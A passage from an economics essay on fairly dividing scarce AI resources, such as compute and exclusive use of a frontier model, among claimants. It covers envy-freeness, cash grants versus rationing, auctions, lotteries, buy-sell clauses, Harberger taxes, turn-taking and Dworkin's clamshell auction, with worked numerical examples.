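An example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues shows why that matters. At a rent of x, each of two tenants gets utility e^(−x) + 2 from the first room and −e^x + 2 from the second. Both functions fall as the rent rises, so both tenants prefer to pay less. But the first room always gives them utility above 2, however high its rent, and the second always gives them less than 2, however much they are paid to live there. Both tenants therefore want the first room at any prices.

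Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute the failure to unbounded utility, but keeping utility between two limits wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Suppose that, for both tenants, the first room's utility falls from 3 towards 2 as its rent rises, and the second room's falls from 2 towards 1. Utility is then bounded and continuous, but both tenants still want the first room at any prices. The theorems hold under the stronger assumption that a large enough price difference always reverses the preference.

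This assumption is probably reasonable for a company, since exclusive use of an AI model is mainly a way to make money. It is more doubtful for a country that fears for its security, or for a patient whose treatment depends on the model, because money can't buy a substitute for a unique asset. But claimants who say that no sum would be enough may be exaggerating to get a larger one.

If the claimants only need to use the model and don't mind others using it too, they can avoid the problem by sharing the model, since its weights are easy to copy. Sharing won't satisfy two countries that each want to keep the model from the other.

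### Cash bids up a fixed supply

Compute is easier to divide than exclusive use of a model, and people can buy it with cash, but cash grants don't increase a fixed supply. Suppose ten citizens each receive a $10 grant, one firm has $900, and they all spend everything they have on the 100 units of compute available. Total spending is $1,000, so the price is $10 a unit. Each citizen gets 1 unit and the firm gets 90. An equal division among the eleven buyers would give each about 9.09 units.

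Larger grants help less than one might expect, because they also raise the price. If each citizen receives c dollars, total spending is 10c + 900 and each citizen gets

100c / (10c + 900) = 10c / (c + 90) units

This equals 9.09 only if c is $900, the same as the firm's budget. The grants then cost $9,000 in total, and the price rises to $99.

| Case | Price per unit | Units per citizen | Units for the firm |
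|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | $9 | 0 | 100 |
| $10 grants | $10 | 1 | 90 |
| $90 grants | $18 | 5 | 50 |
| $900 grants | $99 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| $10 grants, supply can grow at $9 a unit | $9 | 1.11 | 100 |
| $10 grants, firm can use only 50 units | $2 | 5 | 50 |

The $10 grants do move 10 units from the firm to the citizens. But the whole $100 goes to the seller of the compute, raising its revenue from $900 to $1,000. The citizens get the money back if they own the seller, but if a few shareholders own it, the grants make those shareholders richer.

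Whether the citizens envy the firm depends on how we treat the firm's $900. If it counts as the firm's own contribution, a citizen who swapped places with the firm would pay $900 more for 89 more units. A citizen would want to swap only if a unit is worth more than about $10.11 to them. If the $900 is part of what the group should have divided equally, the comparison is 1 unit against 90, and any citizen with a use for more compute envies the firm.

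If supply can grow, a decent amount becomes much cheaper, but a citizen still needs as much money as a rich buyer to get an equal amount. Suppose suppliers can produce as many extra units as buyers want at $9 each. The grants no longer push up the price, so each citizen gets 1.11 units, and the firm still gets 100. A citizen could now get 9.09 units with about $82 instead of $900, but matching the firm's 100 units would still take $900.

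The result also changes if demand is satiable, meaning that a buyer eventually has as much as they can use. If the firm can't use more than 50 units, the citizens' $100 buys the other 50 at $2 each, so every citizen gets 5. Citizens get more than that only if grants exceed $90 each. Up to that point, larger grants only raise the price, from $2 to $18. If instead the citizens can't use more than 1 unit each, the original $10 grants already give them everything they want.

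Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) bases the case for market prices on how supply responds to demand. In competitive industries, a sudden rise in demand mostly increases production. In consolidated industries with "optimized" supply chains, it mostly raises prices, which makes inequality more harmful. The compute market showed both effects in late 2026, when Nvidia's sales and Nebius's rental prices rose. The supply of compute is nearly fixed within a week but can change much more over several years, while the supply of exclusive use of a particular model can't grow at all. Cash is therefore a better remedy for a long compute shortage than for a sudden one.

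The example also assumes that citizens spend their whole grant on compute. Many would probably rather spend some of it on food or rent. Those people are better off with the cash than with 1 unit of compute that they can't sell, even though they end up with less compute.

### Willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need

Quasi-linear utility counts a dollar the same for everyone, but poor people give up more when they spend one, so they bid less for something they need just as much. Condorelli writes willingness to pay as

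value / (1 + r)

where r is higher for people who find it more costly to part with money. A patient for whom an hour of compute has a value of 100, and whose r is 4, will pay only 20. A firm for which it has a value of 50, and whose r is 0, will pay 50 and win the auction.

According to Dimand (2003), in his 1970 article "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality", the economist James Tobin supported both cash payments for the poor, through a negative income tax, and "non-market egalitarian distributions" of essential goods. He therefore saw cash and rationing as complements. Most goods could stay in the market, where cash lets people choose, while a few essentials would be shared equally. Tobin also stressed that the choice between prices and quotas depends on whether supply can expand, as the compute example illustrates.

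Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...?*, turned the question into a formula. A fixed supply provides x̄ units per person. At price p, each person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

Here ε is the person's need compared with the average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to them. λ averages 1 and is higher for the poor. A and B are constants. Weitzman defines the ideal share as x̄ + ε, which is what each person would buy if all incomes were equal.

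An equal ration gives everyone x̄, so it misses the ideal by ε, and its average squared error is the variance of need, V(ε). A market at the price p̂ that clears it gives each person x̄ + ε − Bp̂(λ − 1). It responds correctly to need but adds an error for income, and the average squared error is B²p̂²V(λ). The market therefore does better when

V(ε) > B²p̂²V(λ)

In words, prices work better when needs differ a lot and incomes don't, and rationing works better in the opposite case.

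An invented example with four people shows the errors. The average supply is 10 units, each person's need is 2 above or below average, λ is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor, and Bp̂ is 6.

| | Ideal | Equal ration | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Poor, high need | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 10 | 5 |

In the market, the rich person with low need gets more than the poor person with high need. The average squared error is 9 for the market and 4 for the ration. If Bp̂ were 2 instead of 6, the market's error would fall to 1, below the ration's 4. Weitzman notes that, other things being equal, a higher market price makes rationing relatively more effective, because income then matters more. The case for rationing therefore gets stronger as a good becomes scarcer and its price rises.

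Applying the formula doesn't require measuring anyone's happiness. The market does better if differences between people with the same income account for more than half of the total variation in what people buy. This condition looks hard to meet for compute, since a large AI company buys vastly more than a school, and much of that difference presumably comes from money. But companies don't have needs in the sense that people do, so the formula fits citizens' personal use of AI better than the whole market.

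The envy test can't settle this dispute. An equal ration passes because all the shares are identical. Weitzman's market also passes if we compare only what people buy and what they pay. The poor person with high need could have bought 15 units like the rich one, but preferred to keep the money for other things. There is envy only if the comparison includes people's initial wealth. The proof that a market can be both efficient and envy-free avoids this problem by starting everyone with equal purchasing power.

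Weitzman acknowledges that judging one good in isolation overrides people's choices about how to spend their money and ignores who receives the revenue, which "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He still thinks societies sometimes reason this way about food, medical care, education and legal aid. A book chapter published by Brookings (2016) similarly observes that American society distributes social and political rights equally and universally, even though this sacrifices some efficiency.

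### When a lottery beats an auction

Condorelli considers a public body with identical objects to hand out. It wants them to go to the people with the highest value by its own standard, such as lives saved. It can't observe that value directly, but it can observe some characteristics, such as age, and find out how much people are willing to pay.

If people who bid more also tend to have a higher value, the body should use a market, even if it has no interest in revenue. Condorelli's result means that opponents of markets need to show that willingness to pay is a bad guide to the goal. They often argue that the goal isn't profit, which isn't enough on its own.

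If people who bid more tend to have a lower value, the body would like to favour low bidders, but then everyone would bid low. The best it can do is ignore the bids and use a lottery, or a priority list based on what it can observe. In one of Condorelli's examples, people willing to pay 1 have an average value of about 3.1, while those willing to pay 2 have a value of 2. A lottery is the best method in that case if the applicants otherwise look the same.

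Flu vaccines may be a real example. Vaccinating people who meet many others at work does the most good, but Condorelli suggests that these people tend to have lower incomes and so would bid less.

Mixed methods are best when the relationship between value and willingness to pay changes direction. If value first rises with willingness to pay and then falls, the body should set a maximum bid and hold a lottery among those who reach it, much like selling at a price below the market level and drawing lots among the buyers. If value first falls and then rises, the body should set a minimum bid and give away whatever is left by lottery.

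For compute, the answer probably depends on who is bidding. Condorelli expects willingness to pay to be a fairly good guide to social value for resources such as radio spectrum and oil fields, where buyers who create more value can usually pay more. Commercial uses of compute look similar. But Condorelli also notes that established companies often bid more for spectrum to keep out competitors, which is why some auctions favour new entrants. A leading AI company could have the same motive for buying chips, and its high bid would then be weak evidence of how useful the chips are to society.

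Economists disagree about resale because their models have different goals. Condorelli's lotteries require a ban on resale, since winners would otherwise sell to whoever pays most and undo the allocation. In a related model by Che, Gale and Kim, which Condorelli discusses, the goal is to reach those with the highest willingness to pay, but some of them can't raise the money. A lottery may then beat a market, and allowing resale always helps. So planners should let claimants trade their compute if they think the claimants merely lack cash, but not if they think bids are a bad measure of what matters.

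### The economists' case for cash

The standard case for cash assumes that people know their own needs better than a planner does. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) describes the conventional view, based on the welfare theorems, that governments should leave well-functioning markets alone and, if the result is too unequal, transfer money and let people trade. Someone who receives a compute ration but needs a dentist would prefer the cash. Banning them from selling the ration makes them worse off without necessarily helping anyone else.

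Weitzman accepts much of this argument. Letting people sell their ration tickets makes everyone better off by their own judgement, because those who give up the good are paid for it. But the good may then fail to reach those who need it most. Weitzman also points out that once we start using tickets to improve the distribution of income, there is no obvious place to stop, since we might do even better by giving them all to the infirm or to Bangladesh.

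The main weakness of the case for cash is its reliance on transfers that governments may never make. Weitzman says the compensation is "practically never paid". Governments may also be unable to tell who should receive it. In an earlier version of their work on redistribution through markets (2018), Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour explain that the usual theorem fails when people have private information about their circumstances and can refuse to take part.

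In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) work out what a planner who cares about inequality but controls only one market should do. If sellers are much poorer than buyers, or the reverse, the planner should tax the trades and give the proceeds to the poorer side as equal cash payments. The Becker Friedman Institute explains that sellers who are desperate for cash accept low prices, which keeps the market price low.

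If the inequality is among the buyers themselves, it may be better to hold the price down and ration the good, provided that people's behaviour in the market reveals who is poor. Some buyers will pay more to be certain of getting the good, while others, who are likely to include more of the poor, will risk missing out in return for a lower price. The drawback is that some units go to people who value them less than others do. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, a later paper by Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), makes the same trade-off for public resources of varying quality, and also lets the planner use visible labels to decide who gets what and at what price.

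For compute, these results support equal cash grants, which a tax on rentals could fund, when the main divide is between the owners of data centres and everyone who rents from them, and cheap, rationed access when it is between rich and poor users who compete for the same chips. Both divides exist, so a planner might well want both a tax and a ration, which is close to the combination of cash and equal shares that Tobin proposed in 1970.

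## How can the claimants' valuations be found when there is no market price?

To choose who gets the asset and how much the others receive, an organiser needs to know what it is worth to each claimant. Without a market price, the organiser has to ask them. Claimants who know how their answers affect the payments have a reason to lie.

### Why claimants misreport

In the earlier example, the drug company, the army and the education ministry value six months' exclusive use of a model at $90 million, $60 million and $30 million. Suppose the highest bidder takes the model and pays each of the others a third of the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true valuations, the company wins and pays the other two $20 million each.

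If the army bids 84 instead of 60, the company still wins, but each payment rises from 20 to 28. The army gains 8 by lying, and so does the ministry, which did not change its bid. The company now pays 56 in total instead of 40. Any payment from 20 to 30 makes the division envy-free by the true valuations, so the army's lie only moves the payment towards the top of that range.

The lie is risky if the army doesn't know the company's valuation. If the company values the model at only 81, the army wins with its bid of 84. It then has to pay 27 to each of the others and is left with 60 − 54 = 6, whereas it would have received 20 by bidding honestly. The army also ends up with the model even though the company values it more.

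Basing the payment on the winner's own bid only shifts the incentive to misreport to the company. If it bids its true value of 90, it pays 30 to each of the others and keeps 30. If it bids 63, it still wins, but pays 21 to each and keeps 48.

### Truthful rules lose money

In a second-price auction, claimants can't gain by misstating their valuations. The highest bidder takes the model and pays the second-highest bid, here 60, to someone outside the group. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether they win but not what they pay. However, the group loses the 60, and the army and the ministry get nothing for their equal claims.

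The obvious remedy, returning the 60 to the claimants in equal parts of 20, recreates the rule the army exploited, because the second-highest bidder then gets a third of whatever it bids. The company would have 90 − 60 + 20 = 50 and the others would have 20 each.

Part of the money can be returned without spoiling the incentives, as long as each claimant's rebate depends only on the other claimants' bids. For example, each could receive a third of the second-highest bid among the others. The company and the army would get 10 each and the ministry 20, so 20 of the 60 would still leave the group. The army would also envy the ministry.

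No other rebate solves the problem in general. Fujinaka and Sakai (2005), in *Allocations most realizable through strategic manipulation*, explain that only one family of rules, named after Theodore Groves, will always give the asset to the claimant who values it most and make honest bidding each claimant's best choice whatever the others bid. None of these rules achieves budget balance, so an organiser has to give up at least one of guaranteed honesty, efficiency and budget balance.

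### Where strategic bidding leads

Even if claimants lie about their valuations, the resulting division may still be envy-free by their true ones. Tadenuma and Thomson (1995), in *Games of Fair Division*, prove that claimants can manipulate every rule that selects an envy-free division. But they also show that when the reports are in equilibrium, meaning no claimant can gain by changing only their own, the possible outcomes are exactly the divisions that are envy-free by the claimants' true valuations.

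Suppose the winner pays each of the others a third of the winning bid. The company bids 75 and the army bids just under 75, so each payment is 25. The army could win by bidding more than 75, but it would be left with less than 10 instead of 25. The company would get about 25 instead of 40 if it dropped below the army's bid. Neither has reason to change its bid by more than a trivial amount, and similar pairs of bids can be stable with any payment from 20 to 30.

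Tadenuma and Thomson's result mainly suits rules that may select more than one division. Fujinaka and Sakai extend it to a large class of rules that select only one, by ignoring arbitrarily small gains. This class includes the Shapley value, which gives envy-free divisions when everyone is strategic, though not when everyone is honest.

However, an organiser can't achieve any other distributional aim this way. If the claimants bid strategically, choosing the maximin rule to help the worst-off claimant doesn't guarantee the maximin payment, because every payment in the range is a possible outcome. The results also assume that the claimants know each other's valuations, which may be true of former business partners but probably isn't true of a drug company and an army.

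### Sealed bids between two owners

Suppose the ministry drops out, and the company and the army each own half of the right to use the model. By their own valuations, a half is worth 45 to the company and 30 to the army. A sealed-bid auction then has three steps:

1. Each side secretly bids for the other's half.
2. The higher bidder takes the whole asset.
3. The higher bidder pays the other side a price set by one or both bids.

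The price can be the winner's bid, the loser's bid or the average. *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions* (Brown and Velez, 2019) notes that the web service Fair Outcomes uses the average for its "fair buy-sell" procedure. With honest bids of 45 and 30, the company would pay 37.5.

Any price from 30 to 45 is envy-free here, and the choice of formula affects which side does better. The company has a reason to bid low if the winner's bid sets the price, and the army has a reason to bid high if the loser's bid does. Brown and Velez assume that people choose better bids more often than worse ones but don't always find the best one. In this example, their theory predicts a price of roughly 30 to 35 under the winner's-bid formula and 40 to 45 under the loser's-bid formula, if enough bids outside the envy-free range are possible.

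A laboratory experiment tested the formulas with both sides knowing each other's valuations. As predicted, the winner-bid auction favoured the side that valued the asset more, and the loser-bid auction favoured the other side. The average-bid auction favoured neither side, but it was less reliable than the winner-bid auction at giving the asset to the side that valued it more.

### The buy-sell clause

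Many partnership agreements contain a buy-sell clause, or Texas shoot-out. One partner names a price for half of the asset, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. This procedure is a version of "I cut, you choose", so the chooser never envies the proposer. The proposer can also rule out envying the chooser by naming half of what they think the whole asset is worth.

A proposer who knows the other claimant's valuation can take nearly all of the gain, and the outcome is still envy-free. If the company knows that a half is worth 30 to the army, it names a price just above 30, and the army sells. If the army proposes and knows that a half is worth 45 to the company, it names a price just below 45, and the company buys.

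A proposer who has to guess the other partner's valuation can lose the asset to a partner who values it less. Suppose the company values the model at 90, expects to be the buyer, and names a price of 38 for a half share. If the army values the model at 80, a half is worth 40 to it, so it buys. The company receives 38 but would rather be in the army's place, where it would have 90 − 38 = 52. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) point to this flaw in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* when they argue that a bidding game could improve on the clause.

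### How equal do the ownership shares have to be?

Cramton and colleagues ask when partners can always give their jointly owned asset to whichever of them values it most. They require that the budget balance and that every partner expect to do at least as well as by keeping their share. They assume that the partners have enough cash and that their valuations are independent draws from one commonly known distribution. They avoid the impossibility result by requiring only that honesty be the best policy on average, given that distribution.

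They prove that equal shares always work and sole ownership never does. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the distribution. If there are two partners, and every valuation from zero to some maximum is equally likely, the condition is

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3

where r₁ and r₂ are their shares. The larger share can therefore be at most about 79%. The limit rises to 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

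Large shares make honest valuations harder to get because their owners know whether they will probably buy or sell. Someone who owns 95% of a model will almost certainly sell most of what changes hands, or sell nothing, so they gain by exaggerating its value. Someone with an equal share may end up either buying or selling, and exaggeration helps them if they sell but hurts them if they buy.

Under the theorem, a voluntary, budget-balanced procedure can give a model to whoever values it most when the claimants have equal rights to it, but no such procedure can guarantee that a company that owns a model outright will sell whenever someone else values it more. The theorem assumes that the partners are alike before they learn their valuations. If one partner is known to be more likely to buy, giving that partner a larger initial share can make an efficient outcome easier to reach.

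Cramton and colleagues' bidding game works whenever any procedure can. The highest bidder takes the asset, and each partner i pays

bᵢ − (average of the others' bids)

so the payments sum to zero. Losers may have to pay too, which makes a bid rather like buying lottery tickets. Partners with larger shares receive compensation before the bidding starts, and calculating it requires knowing the distribution of valuations. With equal shares no compensation is due, so the organiser doesn't need that information.

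Efficiency doesn't guarantee an envy-free result, though. Suppose the company and the army own half each, and all valuations from 0 to 100 are equally likely. The equilibrium bid is v²/200, so the company bids 40.5 and the army bids 18. The company pays 22.5, less than the 30 the army needed to avoid envy. Before the bids were opened, the army could expect to end up with about 34.7, so it was willing to take part.

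The ordinary average-bid auction does better in this case. The equilibrium bids are about 38.3 and 28.3, which gives an envy-free price of about 33.3. But Cramton and colleagues find that such simple auctions work reliably only when the shares are very close to equal.

### Declaring a price and paying tax on it

Another approach is to have the holder declare a price for the asset, pay a tax on that price, and sell to anyone who offers it. Economists often call this a Harberger tax, after Arnold Harberger. Holders who set the price too high pay too much tax, and those who set it too low may have to sell the asset for less than it is worth to them.

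These two risks balance only at the right tax rate. Let v be the holder's valuation, P the declared price, τ the tax rate, and q(P) the chance that someone buys at that price. The holder can expect

v + q(P) × (P − v) − τP

When the owner's price P equals their true value v, raising P by a dollar adds q(v) dollars to their average revenue from a sale and τ dollars to their tax. So an honest price is best for the owner when the tax rate, τ, equals the chance of a sale at that price, q(v).

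Suppose the company holds the model, which it values at 90, and the best outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120. The chance of a sale at 90 is then 25%. With a 25% tax, the company declares 90. With no tax it declares 105, and with a 50% tax it declares 75.

A tax rate that leads the company to declare its valuation honestly may still leave the other claimants envious. A 25% tax on 90 raises 22.5, or 11.25 each for the army and the ministry. In the company's place, the army would have 60 − 22.5 = 37.5, much more than its 11.25. Paying the army and the ministry 20 each would take a tax of about 56%, and the company would then declare only about 71.

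The forced sale may also deter a company from reorganising its laboratories around a model, because it could lose the model halfway through a project. A charity with little cash would have to declare a low price to afford the tax, and a richer buyer could then force it to sell.

### When nobody knows what the model is worth

So far the claimants have known their own valuations and differed in what they could do with the model. Economists call these private values. With a common value, the asset is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The value of a new frontier model is partly private and partly common. A drug company and an army want it for different things, but both have to guess how capable it is and how soon competitors will catch up.

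When an asset is worth the same to every claimant but they estimate its value differently, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose a model is worth 60 to each of three claimants, but they bid their estimates of 45, 60 and 75. If the winner pays each of the others a third of the winning bid, they get 25 each and the winner is left with 60 − 50 = 10. The only envy-free payment was 20 to each, which would have left all three with 20.

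The estimates were right on average, but the highest of several is usually too high. If errors are equally likely to be anything from −15 to +15, the highest of three estimates is 7.5 too high on average, and the highest of nine is 12 too high. A careful bidder therefore works out what the model is probably worth if everyone else's estimate is lower, and bids less. Co-owners also face the opposite risk. A claimant who loses the auction learns that someone else was more optimistic, so the claimant may have sold their share too cheaply.

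The problem is worse when one claimant knows more than the other. Suppose the ministry and the company each own half of a model that is worth either 40 or 80 to both, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The model is worth 60 on average, so the ministry names a price of 30 for a half, at which the company can either buy or sell. If the model is worth 80, the company buys and the ministry gets 30. If it is worth 40, the company sells and the ministry is left with 10, the model's value minus the price. The ministry therefore gets 20 on average, although its half is worth 30 on average.

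If the company has to name the price, a false price could backfire, because the ministry might choose the side the company wanted. So the developer of a model, which presumably knows most about it, should name the price and let the other claimant choose. An organiser could also let every claimant test the model before bidding.

To handle the remaining uncertainty, Peters describes drawing many plausible sets of valuations and choosing the division that is envy-free in as many of them as possible. Finding that division is NP-complete in general, but with a single asset the only choices are who holds it and how large the payment is.

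### Laboratory tests of partnership dissolution

Oechssler and Roomets (2023), in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, tested how well people divide an asset of uncertain value. Their 220 subjects worked in pairs. Each partner had €10 and owned half of an asset that would pay €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. Nobody knew the mix of colours. Every subject tried an average-bid auction, a buy-sell clause and five minutes of free bargaining by chat, with a new partner each time. A questionnaire then measured how much each subject valued a similar asset.

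| Method | Asset went to the higher valuer | Share of possible value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Average-bid auction | 64% | 85% |
| Buy-sell clause | 61% | 83% |
| Free bargaining | 45% | 58% |

Free bargaining did badly mainly because 32% of pairs reached no agreement and lost the asset. In one pair, a subject demanded more than €17, the partner refused, and they let the asset expire although they still had time left. In similar experiments with certain values or known odds, around 90% or more of pairs reached agreement. Oechssler and Roomets suspect that the unknown odds caused the breakdowns but have no conclusive evidence.

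The two formal methods weren't very accurate either. Picking a partner at random would have succeeded at least half the time, since ties counted as successes. Subjects choosing between buying and selling should have raised their cut-off price by 50 cents for each extra euro they thought the whole asset was worth. They raised it by about 7 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Errors in the questionnaire may explain some of that gap.

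In an earlier experiment, *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012) found the buy-sell clause slightly more efficient than a winner-bid auction when partners did not know each other's valuations. This was because many subjects bid their true valuations, especially under the clause. The two experiments used different auctions and different kinds of asset, so they don't settle which method is better, but both suggest that many people don't bid as the theory predicts.

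### Do people choose envy-free divisions?

When people can negotiate freely and see each other's payoffs, they mostly try to equalise the payoffs. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) had 204 participants in Bonn divide imaginary goods in groups of two or three. Each good had different cash values for different people. Participants earned €9 on average. Pairs chose an envy-free division 51% of the time. Groups of three did so about 22% of the time, or 31% if we include divisions that left some envy but used the money only to reduce it. When the payoffs were known, both pairs and groups of three chose the smallest possible payoff gap 70% of the time.

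In one round, three people divided three goods and 8 units of money. The goods were worth the following amounts to them:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B and person 3 gets C, their payoffs are 45, 40 and 45. Person 3 envies person 1, and 5 units of money would remove that envy. But half of the 16 groups gave 6 units to person 2 and 1 to each of the others, so that everyone had 46. No group chose an envy-free division.

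Envy-freeness had a small effect of its own. Herreiner and Puppe compared two sets of 72 negotiations between pairs. When the most equal division was also envy-free, 66 pairs chose it. When it left someone envious, 62 pairs chose it and 4 chose an unequal but envy-free division. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04).

The experiment put the envy test at a disadvantage, because the goods were only a means of getting cash and the screens showed both sides' payoffs. A drug company can't see what a model is worth to an army, so comparing payoffs would be much harder. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that envy-freeness might matter more when people know only their own preferences, but they didn't test this.

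Gal and colleagues analysed 1,358 real rent disputes submitted to Spliddit in 2015, involving 3,682 flatmates. Their finding that users rate the maximin division as fairer is based on responses from 46 of the 344 people they invited. Each participant received $10 and saw their own case, with the other flatmates' valuations slightly altered for privacy. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their own share 4.27 on average under the maximin rule and 3.19 under an arbitrary envy-free division. They rated the other flatmates' shares 4.15 and 2.82.

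One participant, who was only $21 ahead under the arbitrary division while a flatmate was $825 ahead, complained of overpaying. Like the Bonn experiment, this suggests that people care about the gap in gains even when nobody would swap. The study can't show whether people prefer envy-free divisions to ones that aren't, because both options were envy-free.

### From small stakes to large ones

Gal and colleagues don't think strategic behaviour matters much in rent division. Spliddit users enter their valuations without seeing anyone else's, and most don't know how the algorithm works. Their valuations must also add up to the total rent, so anyone who exaggerates one room's value has to understate another's.

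None of this protects the division of a frontier model against lying. In the example at the start of this section, the army gained $8 million by lying, enough to pay for expert advice on how to bid. When there is only one asset to divide, a claimant can also exaggerate its value without having to lower its stated values for other items. Honesty among flatmates and students is therefore weak evidence that companies and governments would be honest.

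On the other hand, higher stakes should reduce confusion. Oechssler and Roomets expect some of their subjects' mistakes to be rarer in real dissolutions, and they think their efficiency figures are at the low end. It is harder to say whether negotiations would break down as often. A government has more to lose from a failed deal than a student with a €20 asset, but it may have more to gain by holding out. It might also bid to keep the model from a rival, a motive these experiments didn't include.

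The bias Brown and Velez found seems more likely to carry over, because it comes from who sets the price. Better advice would help a company lower a winning bid or an army raise a losing one. For two claimants with equal shares, that is a good reason to base the price on the average of their bids, even if doing so is somewhat less efficient.

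## Can turns, lotteries or a special currency replace cash?

Dividing one asset with cash requires a winner who can pay and claimants who report their valuations honestly, but a lottery requires neither. Suppose the drug company, the army and the education ministry each get a one-third chance of six months' exclusive use of the model, which they value at $90 million, $60 million and $30 million respectively. All three hold the same ticket, so none can prefer another's. The tickets' expected values are $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, a third of each claimant's own valuation, so the lottery is also proportional.

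After the draw, one claimant has the model and two have nothing. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) makes the same point about giving everything to one randomly chosen person, which is envy-free before the draw but causes a great deal of envy afterwards.

Everyone does better with cash when the company can afford to pay. If the company pays each of the others 25, the three end up with 40, 25 and 25, compared with an average of 30, 20 and 10 from the lottery. The lottery loses value because two times out of three the model goes to someone who values it less than the company does.

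Some researchers look for lotteries that are also reasonably fair after the draw. They usually accept an outcome if any envy would end once some single item was removed from the envied share. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) discusses a stricter version, in which removing any item must end the envy. Neither test helps when there is only one model to allocate, because removing it from the winner's share leaves nothing to envy, so every outcome passes.

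### Before the draw or after it?

In economists' standard theory of choice under risk, a lottery has no value in itself. If giving the model to the army would be as good as giving it to the ministry, tossing a coin between them is just as good as giving it to the army. The economist Peter Diamond objected that most people would consider the toss fairer because it gives both a chance.

The philosopher John Broome explains this intuition by treating the chance as a partial substitute for the good. When two people have equal claims to a model that only one can have, each can still be given a 50% chance of getting it. Saunders (2008) takes a similar view in *The equality of lotteries*, which defends lotteries for school places in Brighton and Hove, where their use caused a public outcry. He prefers a lottery to an auction when claims are equal, because a lottery keeps out unjust influences.

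Critics reply that the loser still bears the result. A patient who goes without treatment may agree that the draw was fair and still object to a system that left so much to one draw.

The two views differ less in practice when there are many draws. With one lottery among three claimants, each has a two-thirds chance of getting nothing. With twelve monthly lotteries, the chance of never winning is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. If every month is worth the same, average winnings are equal under one draw for all twelve months and twelve monthly draws, but anyone who cares about the actual outcome should prefer twelve. Exclusive use of a new model is closer to the single draw, so the losers have little reason to be satisfied that it is fair "on average".

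### Taking turns

Turns give every claimant the asset itself instead of a chance at it. They suit compute, because an hour on a chip next week is often worth about as much as an hour today. Two laboratories with steady workloads can alternate weeks on a cluster without envy.

Users who share compute can lend each other idle time when their workloads vary, but they may not get it back. *Credit Fairness* (2026) studies shared pools whose members' needs change over time. A common rule evens out what members get in each round, relative to what they contributed, but ignores earlier rounds, so some members can keep lending without ever receiving anything in return. The paper proposes LendRecoup, a rule that gives lenders credit without wasting capacity.

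Exclusive use of a model is harder to share by turns because its value falls as competitors catch up. Suppose the company and the army share four months of exclusive use and agree on what each month is worth. The value might fall steadily, from 40 to 30, 20 and 10, or halve every month, from 40 to 20, 10 and 5. The table shows what each side gets in both cases (the numbers are invented).

| Order of turns | Steady fall: company / army | Halving: company / army |
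|---|---|---|
| Company, army, company, army | 60 / 40 | 50 / 25 |
| Company, army, army, company | 50 / 50 | 45 / 30 |
| Company, then army for three months | 40 / 60 | 40 / 35 |

If the model's value falls steadily, the company can take the first and last months and neither side envies the other. No order works if the value halves each month, because even if the army kept the model forever after the first month, its 20 + 10 + 5 + … would never reach the 40 that the first month was worth. If each month is worth a fraction d of the month before, monthly turns between two such claimants can't prevent envy unless d is more than a half.

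Shorter turns help if the value comes from using the model, since a one-day head start matters much less than a one-month head start, but not if the value comes from being first. If the company can find a drug and file the patent in one day, the army can't get that patent when its turn comes on the second day.

Turns work better when claimants differ in patience. If the ministry replaces the army as a claimant and values every month at 10, it prefers the last three months to the first month, while the company still prefers the first month.

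Taking turns can also make a cash payment affordable. In the halving case, if the company takes the first month, leaves the army the other three and pays it 2.5, both end up with 37.5. To keep all four months, the company would have to pay 37.5. If there is no cash, they can toss a coin for the first month, and the loser still gets 35 from the other three.

### Dworkin's clamshells

Lotteries and turns allocate the asset without regard to how much each claimant wants it. A special currency lets claimants show what they want most without letting the rich outbid the poor.

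In Dworkin's 1981 essay, castaways want to divide an island's resources equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except for bidding. An auctioneer proposes prices, the castaways say what they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything has a buyer. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes an auction in which the castaways can keep dividing the lots and which ends only when nobody wants to run it again.

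The result is envy-free for the same reason as Thomson's market with equal purchasing power. If everyone has the same budget b and faces the same prices, claimant j's bundle costs at most b, so claimant i could have bought it too. Claimant i chose Aᵢ instead, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ).

This argument doesn't depend on quasi-linear utility or on how claimants value combinations of items. Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Prices at which every item has exactly one buyer are hard to find, and they may not exist when the items are indivisible.

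Identical shares would also prevent envy, but the auction lets people receive different things and charges them for what others give up. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that whoever ends up with an item has paid more than anyone else would. A castaway who wants the only beach therefore gets less of everything else.

A class at Pomona College objected on practical grounds that castaways can bid strategically to hide what they would really pay, and that few people know their ambitions well enough to buy resources for a whole life at once. *Reformulating Equality of Resources* makes the more basic objection that Dworkin never says precisely what kind of preferences the envy test uses.

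### Insurance for unequal needs

If everyone gets the same number of clamshells, a disabled castaway who has to spend most of hers on care is still worse off than the others. Dworkin asks how much insurance the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of disability and nobody knew their own condition. Society would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay disabled people what that insurance would have paid out.

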